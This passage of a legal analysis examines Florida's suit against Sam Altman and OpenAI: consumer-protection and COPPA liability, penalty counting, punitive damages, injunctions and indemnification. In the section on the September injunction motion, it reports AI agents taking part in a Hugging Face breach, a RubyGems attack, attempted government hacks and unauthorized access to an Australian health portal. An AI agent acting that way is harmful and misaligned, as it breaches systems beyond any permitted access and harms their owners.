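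Florida also accuses the defendants of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, but it doesn't quote a specific statement about how OpenAI tests it. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023, "Before releasing any new system, OpenAI conducts extensive testing." If he later overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, that testimony would be embarrassing. But it would be an awkward basis for liability, because he was speaking to lawmakers about regulation rather than selling anything to consumers. Florida could more easily use it to show that he knew what testing OpenAI had promised.

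Florida would have to rely on Altman's control and knowledge to hold him liable for the company's own advertising. The Corpay decision suggests the state would need evidence that he knew about each advertising claim, such as an email approving the message about teenagers. He may never have seen the farming advertisement.

### Whether warning about AI is a form of disclosure

The state treats Altman's remarks about human extinction as proof that he knew ChatGPT was dangerous. In a deception case, those remarks could help him, because it is hard to accuse someone of hiding a danger he has discussed in interviews for years. He also warned publicly about the unreliability that Florida says OpenAI concealed. In June 2025, he said on OpenAI's own podcast that people trusted ChatGPT to a surprising degree even though AI makes things up.

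Altman's remarks about extinction are weak proof of what he knew, and they are equally weak as disclosure because a parent could not learn from them whether today's chatbot will discuss suicide with her son. The podcast remark is more relevant, but few ChatGPT users will have heard it. The FTC judges advertising by the overall impression it leaves, so a candid comment elsewhere does not normally cure a misleading claim. A notice on the chatbot's screen is a better defense, at least against the claim about wrong answers.

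### Children's data and the meaning of "operator"

COPPA applies to the "operator" of an online service if the service is directed to children or the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. An operator can be an individual, because the law's definition of "person" includes individuals. But the operator must run the service and collect the data, or have someone collect it on his behalf. OpenAI OpCo runs ChatGPT and presumably collects the data for the company's benefit, not Altman's. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that all the "Defendants" are operators because they operate an online service, but it doesn't separately explain why Altman is one.

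The state may not need to prove that Altman was an operator. In *FTC v. Kyle Kimoto, et al*, which involved a federal law on electronic payments, the federal appeals court in California held that Kimoto could be personally liable for his company's violations because Congress treated them as violations of the FTC Act too. Congress treats COPPA violations in much the same way. The FTC has named executives in COPPA cases for years, including the chief executive of the Sendit messaging app in September 2025. But the appeals court threw out Kimoto's liability for another of the company's schemes, so here too a judge would want proof about the particular practice.

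Florida's main difficulty is proving that OpenAI violated COPPA at all. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, so the state relies mostly on arguing that the company had actual knowledge that it was collecting children's data. Florida cites a survey finding that 20% of preteens use AI chatbots, and it alleges that children can enter a false date of birth. The survey suggests that OpenAI must know it has some young users. But actual knowledge usually means knowing that a particular user is a child, and FTC guidance does not require a general-audience service to investigate everyone's age. A false birth date makes such knowledge less likely. Florida would have a stronger case if OpenAI's staff or systems had identified users who told ChatGPT they were nine and the company had kept collecting their data.

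If the state proved this against the company, it would still have to show that Altman knew or should have known about the collection. He has acknowledged that OpenAI needed a better way to determine users' ages, but he was discussing teenagers, whom COPPA does not cover. Reports to him about younger children would be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI also has an argument that COPPA overrides such state claims. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar argument in *Jones v. Google* (2022), holding that COPPA does not block state claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids. The ruling does not bind a Florida judge, but it supports the state's position.

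### The exclusion for personal injury and death

Under section 501.212(3) of the Florida Statutes, FDUTPA does not apply to "a claim for personal injury or death." OpenAI and Altman could use this exclusion against much of the complaint, since the most disturbing cases it describes end in suicide or murder. The exclusion has no exception for the attorney general. If Florida sought compensation under FDUTPA for a shooting victim's family, the claim should fail.

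A request for an injunction or a civil penalty is different because the state would be trying to stop or punish a misleading practice. A death would be part of the evidence, not the loss for which the state sought compensation. In decisions such as *International Harvester*, the FTC has also recognized that a danger to health can make a practice unfair. On that reading, the exclusion limits the money Florida can recover for consumers but leaves most of Counts I to IV intact. It would not affect refunds for people who bought subscriptions because of false claims.

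Altman's lawyers could reply that the legislature meant to leave dangerous products to tort law, and that the state should not avoid that law's limits by renaming an injury claim. That argument has some force against Count I, which overlaps heavily with the product liability counts. It is much weaker against claims about unreliable answers or children's data, which do not require anyone to have been hurt. No Florida appeals court is known to have decided how the exclusion applies to a suit by the attorney general.

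### What counts as a willful violation

Civil penalties require a willful violation, but FDUTPA gives that word an unusually broad meaning that covers any violation where the person "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida would need to show only that a reasonable person in Altman's position would have recognized that his conduct was unfair or deceptive, not that he deliberately broke the law or meant to hurt anyone.

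Altman certainly knew that people could use ChatGPT without proving their age, since anyone could see that. Whether he should have known that this was unfair is a separate question, and the answer is less obvious because many other online services worked the same way. The Hillsborough County Circuit Court separated the issues similarly when it held MV Realty's executives liable and said the state was entitled to an injunction, but left civil penalties for later proceedings. The Florida Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Secures Judgment Against MV Realty* that the executives eventually accepted consent judgments.

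The statute's wording also helps Altman a little. It refers to "his or her conduct," which the state's lawyers changed to "[its] conduct" when they quoted it. The change makes sense for five companies, but the original words matter for Altman. Before penalizing him, a court would have to identify what he did or knowingly allowed, and when he should have realized that it was unfair or deceptive.

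## What Altman could be ordered to do or pay

Uthmeier said on the day he sued that Altman and OpenAI should pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program," according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. The state's complaint ends by requesting civil penalties, damages, punitive damages, legal costs and permanent injunctions against the "Defendants" together, without proposing a separate sum or duty for Altman. How much of a judgment would apply to him depends on the rules for each remedy.

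### Civil penalties

Under section 501.2075 of FDUTPA, a willful violator owes the state up to $10,000 for each violation. A violation is willful if the violator knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The section covers a company's agents and employees as well as the company, so Altman's position does not exempt him.

FDUTPA does not define a single violation, so the total penalty would depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the limit of $10,000 per violation. Courts elsewhere have often counted a violation each time the unlawful conduct reached someone. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), a federal appeals court counted a separate violation for each of the nearly 18 million imitation checks and bonds the publisher had mailed in breach of an FTC order. California's courts counted individual marketing materials in the state's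 case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants. But in 2022 an appeals court struck out the penalties for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the salespeople said.

The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. Low readings of those figures are 2 million and 20,000. With these numbers, the maximum penalty varies enormously depending on how it is calculated.

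| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten unfair practices listed in Count I | 10 | $100,000 |
| Each child under 13 whose data OpenAI unlawfully collected | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each failure toward each of those children, counting lack of notice and lack of consent separately | 40,000 | $400 million |
| Each Florida user whom OpenAI misled about safety | 2 million | $20 billion |

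Counting each child once is the most natural method for Count IV, because COPPA's duties concern individual children and their parents. This method would not produce the "billions" that Uthmeier mentioned to reporters, which would require at least 200,000 violations. To reach that number, the state would have to include adults or find several violations per child.

Altman's own maximum could be much lower than OpenAI's. Suppose a judge found that he should have known about the unlawful data collection only from January 2026 onward, and that OpenAI collected data from 5,000 of the 20,000 children after that. OpenAI could then owe up to $200 million and Altman up to $50 million.

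That example assumes separate penalties, which fits the statute's reference to "his or her conduct." A federal appeals court in New York read similar wording in securities law that way in *SEC v. Pentagon Capital Management* (2013). The trial judge had ordered an investment firm and its chief executive, Lewis Chester, to pay a $38.4 million penalty jointly. The appeals court rejected joint liability because a penalty had to reflect each defendant's own conduct. The decision doesn't bind a Florida judge. With separate penalties, Altman would not owe OpenAI's penalty, but the state could seek a second $10,000 from him for the same violation.

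Judges rarely impose the maximum. Section 501.2075 sets no minimum and lists no factors, though a judge may waive the penalty for a defendant who has already repaid consumers in full. A Florida judge could use the federal factors from *Reader's Digest*, which include the defendant's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the defendant's ability to pay and the benefit he gained. The court in that case upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the trial judge imposed half the maximum for each violation. For 20,000 children, a penalty of ten cents per child would total $2,000, while half the maximum per child would total $100 million.

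Altman's wealth would count against him under these factors, but his lack of OpenAI shares would help him. The US and Florida constitutions also prohibit excessive fines, so a penalty close to $20 billion is very unlikely.

### Damages and repayment

The Florida Attorney General's Office said it was seeking damages "on behalf of the people of Florida." FDUTPA allows the attorney general to recover the actual damages of consumers and government bodies, but Florida courts define those damages narrowly. In *Rollins v. Heller* (1984), burglars robbed a couple whose alarm had failed. The appeals court measured their FDUTPA damages by the value of the alarm, not of the stolen property. By the same measure, someone who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT could recover at most $240 for a year. A free user has lost no money, although the state argues that users also give their data in exchange for the service.

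The state's own losses are harder to identify. In paragraph 307 of its complaint, the state alleges "severe economic costs" to Florida and its communities but does not say what it spent. It might mean spending on mental health treatment, policing or help for schools, but it would still have to connect some of that spending to Altman.

On the negligence and product liability counts, section 768.81 of the Florida Statutes would limit Altman's share of the damages to his percentage of the fault. If a jury found $10 million in damages and assigned him 10% of the fault, he would owe $1 million. OpenAI would ordinarily be liable for that $1 million too, because he was doing its work.

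The consumer protection counts could expose him to a much larger share. In *FTC v. Stefanchik* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld an order for more than $17 million against John Stefanchik and his company over a course on buying mortgages. The sum was based on customers' losses rather than Stefanchik's earnings. The US Supreme Court has since ended the FTC's power to recover money under the provision used in that case, but section 501.207 of FDUTPA expressly allows a Florida judge to order repayment to consumers. The state could therefore ask Altman to help refund subscriptions even though the money went to OpenAI.

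Disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up his gains, would probably cost Altman little. OpenAI reported paying him about $76,000 in 2023, and he received no shares in the 2025 restructuring. He has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, so he may have benefited indirectly, but Florida would need to trace any such gains to the unlawful conduct.

FDUTPA also has a partial defense for honest mistakes. If a violation resulted from a genuine error despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it, the state can recover under section 501.207 only what the violator gained. For Altman, that might be almost nothing. But to use the defense, he would have to show that OpenAI's safety procedures were reasonable, and the state attacks those procedures in its account of the GPT-4o launch.

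### Punitive damages

Punitive damages punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. Under section 768.72 of the Florida Statutes, a plaintiff must show the judge evidence that provides a reasonable basis for punitive damages and get permission before adding a claim for them. In *Globe Newspaper Co. v. King* (1995), the Florida Supreme Court read this as giving defendants a right not to face the claim until the judge has ruled. Until then, the plaintiff also can't demand information about the defendant's wealth.

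The Florida Attorney General follows this rule in Counts VI, VII and VIII, where the state only "reserves the right to seek punitive damages," but ignores it in the closing requests, which ask outright for "treble and punitive damages." Altman could ask the judge to strike the request for punitive damages, and he should succeed unless the state has permission. Florida could still ask again after discovery. As for treble damages, FDUTPA provides for actual damages instead, and the state cites no other law that would allow them to be tripled.

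To win punitive damages from Altman, Florida would need clear and convincing evidence that he was personally guilty of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Paragraph 255 of its complaint repeats the statute's definition of gross negligence almost word for word, apparently to meet this test. Strict liability alone would not be enough, so Counts VII and VIII could support punitive damages only if the state also proved what Count VI requires. The best support for the motion would be evidence that Altman ignored a specific warning about users, which the state needs for Count VI anyway.

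Section 768.73 usually limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. If Altman owed $1 million in compensatory damages, he could owe up to $3 million more in punitive damages. The limit rises to four times the compensatory damages or $2 million, whichever is greater, if the conduct was motivated solely by unreasonable financial gain and a policymaker knew that it was dangerous and likely to cause injury. No limit applies if the defendant specifically intended to harm the plaintiff and did so, which Florida does not allege.

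If Florida proves its case against Altman, OpenAI could end up paying more than he does. A company can owe punitive damages for an employee's gross negligence if its officers knowingly condoned it, and Altman is OpenAI's most senior officer. If he personally disregarded a known danger, OpenAI would struggle to blame the decision on a rogue employee.

### Permanent injunctions

Florida asks the court to permanently forbid the defendants from continuing the alleged violations, misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. It also asks the court to stop them from collecting data from children under 13 unless they notify parents, get parental consent, let parents review the data, collect no more than necessary and keep the data secure. Altman could obey most of these orders only by giving instructions at OpenAI.

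The state did not need to sue Altman to bind him to an injunction against OpenAI. Under Rule 1.610 of the Florida Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction against a company also binds its officers once they have notice of it. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *Wilson v. United States* (1911) that an order to a corporation is in effect an order to the people who run it. If a judge ordered OpenAI to stop collecting young children's data and Altman had his staff continue, the judge could hold him in contempt even if he had never been a defendant.

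That indirect duty would normally end when he left OpenAI, unless he helped the company evade the order from outside. It would not cover his work at Tools for Humanity, the company he co-founded to verify people's identities by scanning their eyes. An order against him by name could cover that work and could continue to bind him after he left OpenAI. Section 501.207 lets a judge place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities and require him to give up his interest in a business. A moderate version might resemble the FTC's order against Drizly's chief executive, which applied to him at future companies. Florida has not yet requested anything so specific for Altman, although it asks for "other and further relief."

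Altman has already been subject to a court order personally. In a trademark dispute with a start-up called IYO, a federal judge in California temporarily barred both him and OpenAI from using the name "io." IYO later sought sanctions against both over a post on OpenAI's website. Because the order named him, Altman had to answer an accusation that he had personally disobeyed the judge. She found no violation and therefore did not consider punishment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges Sanctions for Website Post in ‘io’ Trademark Suit* (2025). She later granted IYO a longer-lasting preliminary injunction, Daily Journal's *OpenAI barred from "io" branding in trademark fight* (2026) reported.

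### The September request for a temporary injunction

Florida's September 28, 2026 motion asks for much more than the state requested in June. *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (Rohrer, 2026) and *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describe the motion's terms.

| Proposed term | Did the June complaint request it? |
|---|---|
| No development of AI models without independent safety guardrails | No |
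| No use of ChatGPT by minors in Florida | No; it complained of weak age checks but did not request a ban |
| No collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Yes |
| No false claims that ChatGPT is safe, accurate or reliable | Yes, in similar words |
| No human-like traits, including first-person language | Indirectly, as an alleged violation of FDUTPA |
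| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | Indirectly, as an alleged violation of FDUTPA |

Much of the evidence concerns events after June. The state cites a breach at Hugging Face, an American technology company, in which OpenAI's AI agents took part. It also cites an attack on the programmers' service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. Uthmeier called the Australian incident a break-in to a government health care system, while Stan identified the site as a portal for Medicare statistics.

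The motion also relies on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had misbehaved. Walker and Lotz added that the incidents varied in severity and that most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm. To support its claims about children, the state quotes researchers who tested ChatGPT's protections and concluded that "there are no guardrails."

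Florida's other main evidence is statements from people in the industry. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that month, warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." According to the filing, he did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The state also quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that the motion also cites an OpenAI essay called "An Alien Mind" and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, both of which supported enforced slowdowns if necessary.

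The state argues that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" the order it wants and "asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down." The challenge is politically effective, but a person can support rules for a whole industry without agreeing that a judge should stop only his company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, drew that distinction in the statement reported by Walker and Lotz, saying that the company would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company," and that safe development starts with what companies do themselves. He did not address the evidence or Altman's position.

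To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff normally must show that it is likely to win, that it faces irreparable harm, that money would be an inadequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. Florida courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its laws, as in *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), but the state still has to show that it will probably win. The judge could also excuse the state from posting a bond, which usually covers a defendant's losses if an injunction turns out to be wrong. Those losses could be very large if the order halted OpenAI's model development.

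The terms on children's data and misleading claims are the most likely to be granted because they closely match the complaint and FDUTPA. The development ban is much harder to justify. A judge generally can't grant relief the plaintiff hasn't pleaded, although the state could amend its complaint or argue that its nuisance claim is broad enough. Calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" doesn't solve this problem, because the state sued over ChatGPT's effects on Floridians, and an agent that breaks into a computer system in Australia has little to do with those effects. OpenAI would also object that a county judge in Florida should not control research in California on products for the whole world.

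Rule 1.610 also requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. An order requiring "independent safety guardrails" would be too vague unless it identified who must approve them and by what standard. Altman would have a strong personal interest in that detail because he could face contempt if he misunderstood the order.

OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models until it could add safeguards. The state can treat the pause as an admission that the danger is real, and OpenAI can reply that the pause makes an emergency order less necessary. Christiano's comments are also more useful against the company than against Altman, because a director's statement might count as an admission by OpenAI's foundation but would not ordinarily count as one by Altman.

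A court has granted a much narrower order against OpenAI than the one Florida seeks. In April 2026, a California judge required the company to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man's former girlfriend, who had also sued Altman, requested emergency relief in *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). The order kept an existing suspension in place for one identified user, whereas Florida wants to change how millions of people use ChatGPT.

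The press had reported no hearing on the motion by early December 2026. Either side could immediately appeal a ruling that granted or refused the injunction.

### Indemnification by OpenAI

Altman might not have to pay a money judgment himself. Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law allows a company to cover an officer's legal expenses, judgments, fines and settlements in a case like this one if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed that he was serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. Losing the case would not by itself prove that Altman failed to meet these conditions.

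Many possible findings against Altman would be compatible with good faith. An executive can be careless about testing while honestly trying to help his company, and he can violate FDUTPA because he should have known that a practice was unfair. A finding that he knowingly deceived parents would not be compatible with good faith, because Delaware courts treat a deliberate violation of the law as bad faith even when it makes the company money. Gross negligence falls between these cases, and whether it amounted to bad faith would depend on what he knew about the danger.

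If Altman were still an officer or director when the question arose, directors not involved in the case could decide whether he had met the standard, or they could leave the decision to independent lawyers or the shareholders. OpenAI can pay his legal fees before that decision is made, as long as he promises to repay them if he turns out not to qualify.

*Waltuch v. Conticommodity Services* (1996) shows how a settlement can entitle an officer or employee to have the company cover his legal expenses. Norton Waltuch, a silver trader, and his employer faced private lawsuits, which the employer settled for $35 million without any payment from Waltuch. A federal appeals court held that he had therefore succeeded in those suits and that Delaware law required the company to cover his legal expenses, whether or not he had acted in good faith. Waltuch had also paid a $100,000 penalty in a regulator's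 case. The court refused to make the company cover his expenses in that case without proof of good faith, even though the company's charter required it to. If OpenAI settled with Florida and the state dropped Altman without a payment from him, he could make the argument Waltuch made about the private suits.

Section 145 covers only two of the five OpenAI defendants, the foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which are corporations. The other three are limited liability companies, and a separate Delaware statute lets such a company indemnify people against "any and all claims," subject to any limits in its own agreement. OpenAI OpCo might therefore be able to promise Altman broader indemnification than its parent could.

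The terms of any indemnification OpenAI has promised Altman would be in its bylaws, its company agreements or a contract with him. Press coverage of the case has not reported those terms. Large Delaware companies commonly promise their officers as much protection as the law allows, and OpenAI probably offers its chief executive similar protection. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, US securities rules will require it to describe its indemnification arrangements and file its main governing documents.

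### Insurance and who can pay the penalties

Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can protect executives when the company cannot or may not indemnify them. Section 145 lets a company buy this insurance even for conduct that it could not cover itself. But these policies often exclude fines, penalties and claims for bodily injury, which would leave out much of what Florida wants. They also usually exclude deliberate fraud once a court has made a final finding of it.

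State law may also limit what insurance can cover. In *U.S. Concrete Pipe Co. v. Bould* (1983), the Florida Supreme Court held that people cannot insure themselves against punitive damages for their own wrongdoing. Delaware is more permissive. In *RSUI Indemnity v. Murdock* (2021), its Supreme Court allowed coverage for fraud by David Murdock, the chief executive of the fruit company Dole. Like OpenAI's parent companies, Dole was a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, and the court applied Delaware law rather than California's stricter rule. Altman's lawyers would therefore want a Delaware court to decide any insurance dispute.

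The coverage could also be too small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in insurance for AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even at the higher figure, a single $200 million penalty would use up most of the coverage, if the policy covered penalties at all. OpenAI also faces many other lawsuits.

Section 145 mentions "fines," so OpenAI could probably reimburse Altman for a civil penalty if he had acted in good faith. Uthmeier could try to prevent that in a settlement by requiring Altman to agree not to seek reimbursement for the penalty, as the federal Securities and Exchange Commission routinely does with defendants who settle.
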